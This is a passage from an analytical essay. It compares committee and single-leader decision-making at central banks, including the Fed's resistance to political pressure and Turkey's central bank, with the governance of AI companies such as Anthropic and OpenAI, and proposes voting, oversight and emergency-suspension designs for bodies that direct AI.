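The benefit of including outsiders depends on whether they make different mistakes from insiders. Suppose five insiders each have an error variance of 1, with a correlation of 0.8 between any two insiders' errors. The average of their estimates has a variance of 0.84. Adding four similar insiders lowers it only to 0.82. Replacing one of the original five with an outsider whose errors are unrelated to the insiders' errors lowers it to 0.60, even if the outsider's error variance is 1.5.

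The example is a best case, because an outsider who reads the same forecasts and studied the same economics as the insiders will share many of their errors. It also averages the members' views, while most committees vote. An outsider who is outvoted 4–1 can change the decision only by persuading colleagues.

Voting records can show whether outsiders dissent more often than insiders, but frequent dissent does not prove better judgment. An outsider and a deputy governor cast the two well-timed dissents at the Bank of England in November 2021, so those votes are not evidence that either kind of member has better judgment.

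The Fed's regional presidents are an imperfect comparison for outside members. They run parts of the Federal Reserve System, but they work away from the chair, and the directors of their own banks appoint them with the approval of the Washington board. Iaryczower and colleagues estimate that the typical president is less well informed about the economy than the typical governor and cares less about reputation. The two groups overlap a lot, however, and an estimated 16% of presidents are more competent than the median governor. If outside members are similar, a central bank may have to give up some expertise to gain independence, unless it gives them enough staff to check the forecasts themselves.

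## Can a committee resist political control better than one governor?

A committee resists political control better than a single governor if its members' terms end at different times and the government cannot easily dismiss them early. In the United States, these protections have so far kept President Donald Trump's appointees from becoming a majority on the Fed's board. Turkey's central bank also had a committee, but the country's president replaced most of its members within seven months, and the bank cut interest rates while inflation was rising.

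### How many seats can one president fill?

A government that wants lower interest rates needs only one compliant appointee if a single governor sets them, but a majority if a committee does. If the members' terms are staggered, the government can fill seats only one at a time.

The Fed's board has seven governors, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms. Their terms last 14 years, and one ends every two years. A president who waits for terms to run out therefore fills two seats in four years and needs a second term in office to fill four.

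The Federal Reserve committee that sets interest rates has 12 votes. Seven belong to the governors, one to the president of the New York Fed, and four rotate among the other 11 regional presidents. The US president appoints none of the regional presidents, and two new governors would hold only a sixth of the votes. Even a US president who filled all seven governors' seats would have appointed only a bare majority, and filling them through expiring terms alone would take 14 years.

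In practice, governors often leave early. If they stay for s years on average, the number of seats a president can fill in four years is:

seats = 7 × 4 / s = 28 / s

If every governor of the Federal Reserve Board serves the full 14 years, a president appoints two of the seven in a four-year term. If governors stay seven years on average, the president appoints four, a majority of the board. Donald Trump in his first term and Joe Biden in his term each appointed four new governors.

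A majority of the board has more power than its votes alone give it. The board approves the appointment of regional presidents and can remove them if it states its reasons in writing. Their five-year terms all end together, most recently in February 2026. Four governors loyal to the White House could in principle have refused then to renew any regional president who wanted higher rates.

### The attempt to remove Lisa Cook

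In August 2025 Trump tried to fire Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor and Biden appointee whose term runs until 2038. Two governors Trump had appointed in his first term, Michelle Bowman and Christopher Waller, were still on the board, and another governor had just resigned. Filling that vacancy and Cook's seat would have given Trump four appointees on the seven-member board, not counting Jerome Powell, whom he had made chair in 2018 and later turned against.

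No president had removed a Fed official since the central bank's creation in 1913, according to Reuters' *Supreme Court rejects Trump’s bid to fire Fed governor Lisa Cook* (2026). The law allows removal only "for cause". Trump accused Cook of committing mortgage fraud in 2021, before she joined the Fed. Cook denies this and argues that Trump wants to force the Fed to lower interest rates.

On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court voted 5–4 to let Cook stay in office while the case continues (Associated Press 2026, *Supreme Court Expands Trump's Powers, Shields Federal Governor Cook*). The same day, it ruled that presidents can fire the heads of other independent agencies at will, even where a law requires cause (Sherman 2026, *Supreme Court says Fed’s Cook can keep her job for now*). Commissioners at those agencies also served fixed terms on multi-member bodies, and the ruling removed their protection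 all at once.

The Court did not decide whether the accusations against Cook would be sufficient cause. In a footnote, it said Trump could try again after giving her proper notice and a chance to respond. In October the White House set up a "committee of inquiry" made up of Trump's chief economic adviser and two other officials he had chosen. Cook's lawyer called it a façade for "a predetermined decision", according to ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026).

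Raw Story's *Trump sics ‘committee of inquiry’ on Lisa Cook* (2026) reported that both sides asked the trial judge on November 6 to pause the court case. The White House panel has scheduled its hearing for December 14, and Cook has declined to attend (EconoTimes' *Lisa Cook Declines Dec. 14 Hearing in White House Removal Inquiry*, 2026). She is still a governor and votes on interest rates.

### A new chair, but no new majority

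The Senate confirmed Kevin Warsh as chair by 54 votes to 45 on May 13, 2026. A dispute over a Justice Department investigation of the central bank had delayed the vote. Powell then stayed on as a governor to help protect the Fed's integrity, an unusual step for a former chair, according to a summary of NPR's reporting in This Was News' *News on May 13, 2026* (2026). His term as a governor lasts until January 2028.

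Appointing Warsh brought Trump no closer to a majority, because Warsh replaced Stephen Miran, another Trump appointee. Trump's choices still held three of the seven seats, and the other voters were the same at the April and July meetings. If the Fed had a single governor, the same appointment would have given Warsh the whole decision.

The November elections created another obstacle by giving Democrats control of the Senate from January 2027. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Kevin Warsh Inherits a Fed Board He Cannot Reshape* (2026) quotes Nick Timiraos of the Wall Street Journal, who raised the possibility that Democrats will not confirm any of Trump's Fed nominees. Removing Cook could then leave her seat empty and the board split three to three between Trump's appointees and the rest, so the president would still lack a majority.

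### Every vote since Warsh took over

The committee has made four interest rate decisions under Warsh. The next is due in mid-December.

| Meeting ended | Decision | Vote | Dissents |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 17, 2026 | Hold at 3.50–3.75% | 12–0 | None |
| July 29, 2026 | Hold at 3.50–3.75% | 9–3 | Beth Hammack, Neel Kashkari and Lorie Logan wanted a rise of 25 basis points |
| September 16, 2026 | Raise to 3.75–4% | 12–0 | None |
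| October 28, 2026 | Hold at 3.75–4% | 10–2 | Lisa Cook and Beth Hammack wanted a rise of 25 basis points |

According to Axios' *Fed saw "upside risks" to inflation, disagreed on rate path* (2026), a few officials had favoured a rate rise but accepted the decision to wait, so the June vote did not show their disagreement.

In July, the other six governors voted with Warsh, while the five regional presidents split three to two in favour of a rise. Without the regional presidents, the vote would have been 7–0. According to the Federal Reserve's minutes, published in August, a few supporters of a rise thought that acting then could prevent steeper increases later.

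Reuters reported that the three dissents at Warsh's second meeting as chair were the most so early in a chair's tenure since February 1970, when Arthur Burns had three at his first meeting. That comparison counts only the meeting at which each chair first faced dissent. Paul Volcker had two dissents at his first meeting in 1979 and four at his second, twice as many in total as Warsh had over his first two meetings.

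The July dissents were not aimed at Warsh in particular, since the same three regional presidents had dissented in April, when Powell was chair, against a hint of future rate cuts (investingLive's *The full statement from the June 2026 Fed rate decision*, 2026). The committee dropped that hint at Warsh's first meeting.

### Did the committee change policy?

Shortly before the September meeting, Trump threatened that unless the Fed cut interest rates, he would halt trade with countries that sell more to the United States than they buy from it. The committee raised rates anyway. Irwin (2026), in *Fed raises rates a quarter point in first move of Warsh era*, writes that Warsh had to choose between disappointing the president and losing credibility with investors and colleagues.

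It is much harder to say whether the committee pushed Warsh into raising rates. The three dissenters got the rise they wanted seven weeks after they asked for it, which could mean their pressure worked. But investors had fully expected a rise by September before the July vote, and energy prices rose further over the summer. In August, Warsh had also hinted at a rise. A single governor might have done the same on the same day. The meeting transcripts could show who persuaded whom, but the Fed will not publish them until about 2032.

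The committee would probably have stopped Warsh from cutting rates. In September, 12 of the Fed's 19 policymakers expected one more rise in 2026 and another four expected two. At most three might have preferred a cut, which needs seven votes. A chair who wanted to please the president would have lost the vote or, more likely, never proposed a cut, in which case the voting record would not show the committee's influence.

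A clearer case came before Warsh arrived. Trump appointed Miran, his economic adviser, to the board in 2025. Miran and Waller voted for a cut in January 2026 (ABA Banking Journal), and Miran did so again in April. The committee rejected the cut both times, but Miran could have made it if he had been the single governor.

In October, however, the two dissents did not change the decision. Warsh was on the winning side, as at every meeting so far, and Kashkari and Logan voted to hold after getting the rate rise they wanted in September. Cook dissented for the first time, even though the president, who was trying to fire her, wanted lower rates. This suggests that the threat had not silenced her, but it does not show whether she would have voted differently without it.

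None of these votes has tested the Fed against a president determined to punish its chair. After the September rise, Trump said he was standing by Warsh, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in *How Warsh Raised Rates Without Drawing Trump's Ire* (Goddard 2026). Political pressure could also affect timing without changing anyone's vote. Before the October meeting, economists at the bank Natixis predicted that avoiding a surprise rise would help shield the Fed from White House criticism (Hoffman 2026, *FOMC rate decision could mark return of dissenters, offer clues for December*). Their forecast does not show that any policymaker reasoned this way.

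Presidents also cannot be sure what their appointees will do. Waller wanted a rate cut in January but by November supported a possible rise in December, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Debate Widens as Warsh Rejects Routine Forward Guidance* (2026).

### Turkey's committee

Turkey's parliament gave its central bank a monetary policy committee in 2001, and the committee began setting the policy rate in 2006. Its seven members were the governor, four deputy governors, a member of the bank's board and one other appointee. After Turkey adopted a presidential system in 2018, President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan could appoint and dismiss the bank's leaders by decree. Erdoğan believed that high interest rates cause inflation, whereas most economists think they reduce it.

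| Date | Whom Erdoğan dismissed | Latest annual inflation | Next rate decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 6, 2019 | Governor Murat Çetinkaya | 15.7% | Cut from 24% to 19.75% |
| November 7, 2020 | Governor Murat Uysal | 11.9% | Raised from 10.25% to 15% |
| March 20, 2021 | Governor Naci Ağbal | 15.6% | Held at 19% |
| October 14, 2021 | Two deputy governors and another committee member | 19.6% | Cut from 18% to 16% |

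The first dismissal replaced only one of the committee's seven voting members, yet the committee cut interest rates very sharply 19 days later. Inflation had been falling, which was an ordinary economic reason for some reduction. But the six remaining members had also just seen that a governor who kept rates high could be dismissed.

Dismissals did not always lead to lower rates. In November 2020, with the currency collapsing, Erdoğan let the new governor, Ağbal, raise the rate sharply. When Ağbal raised the rate again, from 17% to 19%, Erdoğan dismissed him two days later.

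Erdoğan also replaced two deputy governors in the spring of 2021. By mid-October, five of the committee's seven seats had changed hands in under seven months. At the Fed, it would take at least eight years for five governors' terms to expire.

Turkey's policy rate fell to 14% by December 2021, when inflation reached 36.1%. Inflation peaked at 85.5% in October 2022, and the central bank cut the rate again that month, to 10.5%. Energy prices were rising everywhere, but euro area inflation peaked at only 10.6%, so energy prices cannot explain most of Turkey's inflation.

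### Numbers or removal rules?

Both central banks had committees, so the number of members cannot explain why one resisted and the other did not. The countries differed in their rules on dismissal, their courts' willingness to enforce those rules, and the number of institutions involved in appointments. Turkey's committee was also newer, and the country's president faced much weaker opposition within the state. Two cases are too few to establish which of these differences mattered most.

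Suppose a president has a 30% chance of removing any official who resists. The president would then remove a resistant single governor 30% of the time. If the president instead had to remove at least four of seven committee members, and each attempt succeeded or failed independently, the chance of success would be only 12.6%.

Attempts to dismiss the members are unlikely to be independent. If one court ruling decides whether the president can dismiss any of them, either all seven can be dismissed or none can, and the chance is 30% again. If the president can dismiss anyone at will, as in Turkey, the chance is 100% for both a committee and a single governor. Adding members doesn't protect a committee from a legal weakness they all share, just as it doesn't correct a forecasting error they all share.

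A committee can be more exposed to political control than a single governor when a president is close to a majority on it. Trump has three appointees on the Fed's board and needs one more for a majority. If each of the other four governors faced an independent 30% chance of removal, the chance that at least one would be removed is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%, compared with 30% for a single governor facing the same risk. A replacement would still need the Senate's approval, and a majority of the board would not be a majority of the rate-setting committee.

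A single governor with a long term and strong legal protection might therefore be safer than a member of Turkey's committee, but only until the term ended. The government could then change the whole policy with one appointment. Staggered terms solve that problem but require more than one seat.

### The democratic objection

The protections that stop a president from capturing the Fed also stop voters from changing it. Governor Lisa Cook's term runs past the next three presidential elections. A candidate could win in 2028 on a promise of lower interest rates and, unless governors resigned, appoint only two governors in four years.

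This matters more because setting interest rates is only partly technical. Rate rises hurt borrowers and people who lose their jobs, high inflation hurts people whose wages do not keep up, and the Fed's policymakers choose the balance. In the ruling on other agencies, Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that protecting their heads from removal is "contrary to the separation of powers". Applied consistently, that argument would cover the Fed too, and four justices were not prepared to block Cook's removal while the case continued.

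The objection is strongest against the regional presidents, the members who resisted most. They hold five of the 12 votes, although no elected official appoints them, and they cast four of the five dissents under Warsh.

Supporters of independence usually answer that elected politicians set the goal and can change the law. They also argue that a government facing an election is tempted to cut rates early and leave the inflation until afterwards. Turkey illustrates the danger of political control, but it is not conclusive evidence against it. Voters had a chance to punish Erdoğan in May 2023, when inflation was still around 40%, and they re-elected him, though they may have had other reasons.

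Some countries let the government overrule the central bank openly. Canada's finance minister can give the governor a written directive on monetary policy, which must be made public. In Britain, the Treasury can temporarily take back the power to set interest rates in extreme economic circumstances, but needs Parliament's approval to keep it. These powers preserve democratic control and make a politician take public responsibility for the decision. A president who dismisses officials one at a time over unrelated accusations, as Cook says Trump is trying to do, can change interest rates without having to defend the change.

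## What does this evidence suggest for bodies that direct AI?

The central-bank evidence supports giving several people a real vote on the most serious decisions about AI, mainly as protection against one person's bad judgment. But the support is indirect, because the laboratory groups had a clear goal and saw the results of their decisions within minutes, while a committee at an AI company has a vaguer goal and may never learn whether it was right.

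Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading AI developers, divide power differently. At OpenAI, the chief executive decides whether a new AI model is safe enough to release, but a committee can stop the release. At Anthropic, the founders and an independent trust share the power to choose directors, and it is less clear who has the final say on a release.

### Who can say no at Anthropic?

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, is a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly and for humanity's lasting good.

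Anthropic's board has seven seats. According to the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the directors and can remove them. The seven co-founders jointly control a single share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the other directors. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, reports that the trust elects four directors and the shareholders elect three. Anthropic's stock began trading on November 19, 2026. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, notes that only one of the company's five classes of common stock was for sale.

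Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to have five trustees. In October 2026 it had four, including Ben Bernanke, who led the Fed through the 2008 crisis. The fifth seat had been empty since August, when a trustee left to become an Anthropic executive, according to *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026). Anthropic explained when Bernanke joined that trustees hold no shares in the company and choose new trustees in consultation with it. They serve one-year terms under the original design, described in Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The company's board selected the five original trustees in 2023, and only the chair, Neil Buddy Shah, remains.

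Anthropic's trustees do not vote on whether to release a model. The S-1 expressly denies them authority over daily management and strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). They can advise the company and replace the directors they elected. They also receive notice before certain major actions, and *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) gives the transfer of a sufficiently capable model as an example.

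Some reports describe a stronger trust. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article in German, says the trust can block major decisions under rules that Anthropic had not disclosed. Both accounts could be correct if the trust blocks decisions by replacing directors, but that would be slower than a veto.

The trust had the power to appoint a majority of the board, but it lacked a majority in practice because one of its four seats fell vacant in May 2026 and was still empty in early October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, and under the charter at the time the chief executive normally broke ties.

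Others can also overrule the trust. The 2023 design let a large enough supermajority of shareholders change the trust without the trustees' consent. After reading the 2026 filing, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and employees can together overrule the trustees (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*).

According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board has a safety and risk committee, which had two members in October 2026. But Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement to put a risky release before the board.

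### Who can say no at OpenAI?

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, restructured in October 2025. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, now controls the company and holds a 26% stake in it. Under OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General (2025), the Foundation's board alone appoints the company's directors, and can also remove them, as long as the Foundation holds a special class of stock.

The OpenAI Foundation's board has a Safety and Security Committee that can require safety measures and halt a release even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. The committee began with much less power. When OpenAI created it, its job was to make recommendations to the full board, and the chief executive, Sam Altman, was one of the four members who led it (OpenAI 2024).

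Its chair is now Zico Kolter, who sits on the Foundation's board but not the company's. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation added Paul Christiano, one of Anthropic's original trustees, as a director. He also attends the OpenAI company's board as a non-voting observer. Many of the Foundation's other directors sit on both boards. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that for directors with both roles "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

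For an ordinary release, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the risks and recommends safeguards. Altman, or someone designated in his place, then decides. He is like a single governor with advisers, except that a committee above him has a veto.

According to the campaign Not For Private Gain (2026), Kolter testified at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had used its power to delay model releases. This shows that the veto works in practice, but not whether the delays made the models safer.

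### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive on November 17, 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Employees revolted and investors pressed for his return. Four days later he had the job back, and most of the directors who had dismissed him were leaving.

OpenAI's board had the legal authority to dismiss its chief executive, and it acted quickly. But the company could not operate without its employees and investors, who opposed the decision. A central bank is less exposed to this pressure because it does not have to raise money from investors or compete with a rival for most of its staff. The Fed's governors mainly need protection from politicians, while directors of an AI company also need protection from the people they supervise.

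The episode provides little evidence about whether a committee makes better decisions than one person. An independent review found that a breakdown in trust led to the dismissal, not concern about safety. If the directors made a mistake, employees and investors corrected it.

Halting one model is a smaller step than dismissing a chief executive, so OpenAI's safety committee may find its power easier to use. The committee has not faced a public test as severe as the one the board faced in 2023.

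### Proposals for shared control

*Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, by Fan and Nguyen, discusses a mandatory board committee on security and safety at AI start-ups. Anthropic and OpenAI already have such committees, but a mandate could also determine what the committees must be allowed to do.

A body modelled on a central bank would go further. Its members would hold the legal power to approve or stop the most dangerous AI projects, serve long staggered terms and publish their votes. Its decisions would also apply to every developer in the country, whereas a company committee can stop only its own company's model. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic told investors that it would lose to rivals if it did not use AI to speed up its own development. Mowshowitz concludes that the company will not slow down unless the whole industry does. Directors who believe their company would lose to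 rivals may reject a delay that they would support if it applied to everyone.

A national body would not solve the same problem between countries. It would also have more power than a central bank over what private companies may build, so the democratic objection to unelected policymakers would be stronger.

Shared control can also fail because the wrong people hold it. When Unilever bought the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted independent directors who chose their own successors and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. Fortune (2026) reports that legal scholars now use the term "Ben & Jerry's risk" for the danger that such guardians harm investors and achieve the opposite of what they intended.

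Anthropic's trustees choose their own successors. This protects them from shareholders, but if they choose people like themselves, they may all make the same mistakes. Lacker had a similar worry about how the Fed chooses its regional presidents.

### The case for one leader

Supporters of concentrated control usually cite leaders' knowledge and commitment. Anthropic's filing, quoted by KSL, describes the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". In 2023 Anthropic suggested that young companies often work best with simple governance and few stakeholders, and that checks become more important as a company's effects on society grow. By that reasoning, a company with an expected value of $1.5 trillion should now have strong checks.

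A single leader can also decide quickly and cannot blame colleagues for a bad decision. A committee that votes in secret is less accountable, but publishing each member's vote removes much of that difference.

According to Popular AI, Anthropic's founders vote their special share as a group, and if a majority of them cannot agree, the share's votes generally follow those of ordinary shareholders. At Meta, by contrast, Mark Zuckerberg holds super-voting rights personally (The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*).

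The London experiment weakens the argument that a chief executive should decide alone because they know best. Committees there scored about as well as their best member did alone, so a company that added other voters might lose little accuracy if its chief executive was the best judge, and could gain a good deal if not. The argument from speed is stronger, because committees take more clock time to decide.

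### Do AI bodies meet the conditions?

The table compares the conditions behind the main central-bank findings with those at AI developers.

| Condition | At central banks | At AI developers | Finding that depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed target | Often a number, such as 2% inflation | Partly. The mission is broad and companies also need revenue | Groups of students needed no more data than individuals |
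| Frequent decisions | Usually 4 to 12 a year | Partly. Releases are common, but decisions about extreme risks are rare | London students seemed to learn from one another's votes |
| Measurable results | Yes, after a delay | Rarely. Nobody can observe a disaster that a delay prevented | Groups scored higher than individuals |
| Reversibility | Usually, though the damage may remain | Partly. A company can withdraw a model it hosts, but not copies that others hold | Caution can do less harm than a false alarm |
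| Independent information | Mostly, from official statistics | Rarely. The developer controls most of the evidence | Members can pool judgments only if some of them know or notice different things |
| Legal protection | Strong at the Fed, weak in Turkey | Limited. Anthropic's trustees have one-year terms | The Fed's committee resisted political pressure and Turkey's did not |

The lack of an agreed target mainly slows decisions. Two directors may both want AI to benefit humanity, while one fears releasing a dangerous model and the other fears giving the lead to a less careful competitor. In the consensus model, lasting disagreements like this cause a committee to do nothing in a wider range of conditions. OpenAI has partly dealt with this problem by limiting what it considers. According to Not For Private Gain, the company must consider only the mission when it makes safety and security decisions.

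The lack of measurable results is harder to fix. The laboratory students could learn from the results of their choices, but an AI committee that delays a release will usually not find out what would have happened otherwise.

Forecasts could provide some of this feedback. Before each release, members could privately record the probability that the model will cause a specified kind of incident within a year. Staff could later score each forecast by the squared error:

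score = (forecast − outcome)²

Each forecast is scored by the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the incident happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If the incident happens, a member who gave it a 10% chance scores 0.81, and one who gave it a 40% chance scores 0.36. One incident is little evidence of a member's judgment, but dozens of forecasts about small and medium-sized problems could help identify whose judgment is reliable. They would be much less informative about who can forecast catastrophes, which are too rare to test in the same way.

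### What happens when members disagree?

A monetary policy committee that cannot agree leaves the interest rate unchanged. At an AI company, the result of a disagreement depends on how the rules define the question being voted on.

Suppose a committee of five needs four votes to act, and three members want to stop the release of a model. They can't stop it if the company releases models unless the committee intervenes, but they can if the company needs the committee's approval first. OpenAI's arrangement is closer to the first, because Altman can release a model unless the safety committee intervenes. The caution about acting found in central-bank committees could therefore make an AI company less careful about releases.

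The number of votes needed to stop a release also matters. Suppose each of five members has a 70% chance of recognising a dangerous model and a 10% chance of mistaking a safe one for dangerous, and they make their mistakes independently.

| Votes needed to stop a release | Dangerous models stopped | Safe models stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One | 99.8% | 41.0% |
| Two | 96.9% | 8.1% |
| Three | 83.7% | 0.9% |
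| Four | 52.8% | 0.05% |
| Five | 16.8% | 0.001% |

A single decider with the same ability would stop 70% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, so a simple majority of five does better on both measures. If the committee needs four or five votes to stop a model, it stops fewer dangerous models than one person would.

Letting any two members stop a release blocks more dangerous models than majority rule does, but also more safe ones. If one model in 20 is dangerous, the two-vote rule is better when releasing a dangerous model is more than about ten times as bad as stopping a safe one. Most people would put the ratio far higher than that for a model that might help someone cause mass deaths, but not for one that might give bad tax advice.

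These figures are correct only if members make mistakes independently. If the company's tests miss the danger in a fifth of dangerous models, members can knowingly stop at most 80% of dangerous models under any voting rule.

Israel's rule that any two committee members can force a special meeting suggests a compromise. An AI committee could let two members pause a release for a week or two while all the members examine the evidence and vote.

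### When the clock matters

An economy changes little during a committee meeting, but AI can advance a lot during a long review. It could advance even more if developers succeed in using AI to speed up their own research, which Mowshowitz describes as Anthropic's core business plan.

If the pace of AI development doubled, a committee that met eight times a year would have to meet 16 times to keep the amount of progress between meetings the same.

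A committee that wanted to control the pace of AI development would need a say over companies' internal use of models as well as public releases. A company can use a new model to speed up its own research for months before customers see it, so faster meetings would not be enough if the committee voted only on releases.

Some decisions are more urgent than others. A review before a release may cost the company sales, but the company can usually wait a few days. If someone is stealing a model, or the model is damaging computer systems, even a delay of a few hours may matter.

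In March 2020, the Fed let its chair take some actions without waiting for a vote. An AI company could similarly let one safety official suspend a model immediately, but require the committee to review the decision within two days. The official could not release a model alone. This would limit the damage from a bad emergency decision, because a company can restart a suspended model more easily than it can undo harm from a released one.

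Suspending a model can still cause harm when hospitals or power companies depend on it. The company would have to agree in advance which services must continue and under what safeguards.

### Who checks the facts?

Most of the statistics that Fed policymakers use are available to outsiders, but an AI company's directors depend on the company for test results, incident reports and accounts of what its models do internally. They may therefore vote independently on evidence that someone else has selected. According to Fortune, former OpenAI directors testified at the Musk trial that Altman had misled them, though the jury ruled against Musk.

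Outside evaluators can reduce this dependence. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic is willing to embed them in the company without waiting for the rest of the industry.

Evaluators' terms of access determine how much they can contribute. An evaluator who sees only what the company selects is no better placed than a director. If the company can also edit the evaluator's report, the committee may never hear about a problem the evaluator found.

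Members of a committee responsible for safety need the full report, even if the public gets a shorter one. A company may have good reason to keep some evidence from its competitors, but that does not justify keeping it from the committee.

Evaluators resemble a central bank's staff more than its committee. They can warn of a danger but have no vote, so they also need someone to act on what they find. If one evaluator worked with several developers, a blind spot in its methods could affect them all. Using several evaluators would help, provided they used different methods and did not all study the same material.

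### When every member asks the same AI

Committee members will probably use AI to read long technical reports and assess the risks. This can make the committee less accurate even when it improves each member's judgment.

Suppose five members each form an estimate of how dangerous a model is, with independent errors that have a variance of 1. They all consult the same AI, which makes its own independent error, also with a variance of 1. If each member gives the AI's estimate a weight w, and the committee uses the members' average, the variances are:

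one member = w² + (1 − w)²

committee = w² + (1 − w)² / 5

Without the AI, one member has an error variance of 1 and the five-member committee has 0.20. If every member gives the AI half the weight, each member's error variance falls to 0.50, but the committee's rises to 0.30 because averaging cannot cancel an error that all five took from the same AI.

The committee could reduce its error variance to about 0.17 by giving the shared AI only a sixth of the weight. Alternatively, each member could consult a different AI. If the five AIs made unrelated errors, giving them half the weight together would reduce the variance to 0.10.

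AI models from different companies may make correlated errors, since developers train them on similar material. The shared AI could also be much more accurate than the members. If its error variance were only 0.1, giving it half the weight would lower the committee's error variance to 0.075. Members should then rely on it heavily, but they would need a way to notice when it was wrong.

The simulation of the Fed by Hou and colleagues made accurate predictions, but these do not show that the simulated members made independent mistakes. Giving five copies of a model different roles may produce a lively discussion without producing five independent judgments.

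If a committee uses an AI model to help evaluate that model or its successor, a flaw in the model could affect both the system under review and the advice about it. To guard against this, members could write down their own assessments before consulting an AI, and at least one member could work without it.

### Which designs have the best support?

In the table below, "experimental" means a laboratory study tested the underlying idea on people. "Observational" means the evidence comes from real central banks. "By analogy only" means the idea follows from theory, or a central bank uses it but nobody has shown that it improves decisions. None of the studies tested an AI company, so even the experimental findings apply to AI companies only by analogy.

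| Design for an AI body | Closest evidence | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Several people decide together | Student groups outscored individuals at Princeton, Berkeley and in London | Experimental |
| A release does not go ahead merely because the committee cannot agree unanimously to stop it | Puca and colleagues' groups did worst when one answer won unless all five members opposed it | Experimental, from one study |
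| Members have different sources of information and can discuss them | Discussion seemed to help London committees whose members received private signals | Experimental, but from only three committees |
| The committee has between five and nine members | Inflation was lowest with medium-sized committees | Observational and weak |
| The committee records discussions and votes by name | Newer Fed members prepared more after they knew transcripts would become public, but open disagreement fell | Observational and mixed |
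| One official has limited emergency powers | The Fed's chair acted between meetings in March 2020 | Observational, from one crisis |
| Members have long, staggered terms and cannot easily be dismissed | The Fed and Turkey responded differently to political pressure | Observational, from two cases |
| Outside members have their own staff | People with different errors should improve a group | By analogy only |
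| Two members can force a short pause | Two members of Israel's committee can call a special meeting | By analogy only |
| Members consult different AI models | Averaging works better when errors are unrelated | By analogy only |

The first design has the strongest evidence, but it is also the most general. The evidence does not show whether the committee should be a company's board, a trust or a regulator. It also does not show that a voting committee does better than a chief executive who listens carefully to advisers.

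For outside members, independence should mean more than owning no shares. The prospect of a job is another possible tie, as the case of the trustee who left to become an Anthropic executive shows. A trustee who hopes to work at the company may be reluctant to oppose it. Requiring trustees to wait a few years before joining the company would reduce that incentive, but it would also make some experts less willing to serve.

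Longer, staggered terms would help too. Anthropic's five trustees could all come up for reappointment in a single year. With staggered five-year terms, one seat would open each year, and replacing a majority would take three years if nobody left early. According to KSL, the company plans something similar for its board: once most of the founders have gone, directors will serve three-year terms in three groups of similar size.

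Publishing the reasons for a vote could be riskier for a body that directs AI than it usually is for a central bank, because the reasons for stopping a model may include details that would help an attacker or a competitor. A committee could give the full reasons to a regulator at once, publish the result and each member's vote within weeks, and release the discussion years later. Members would still know that others would eventually judge their work.
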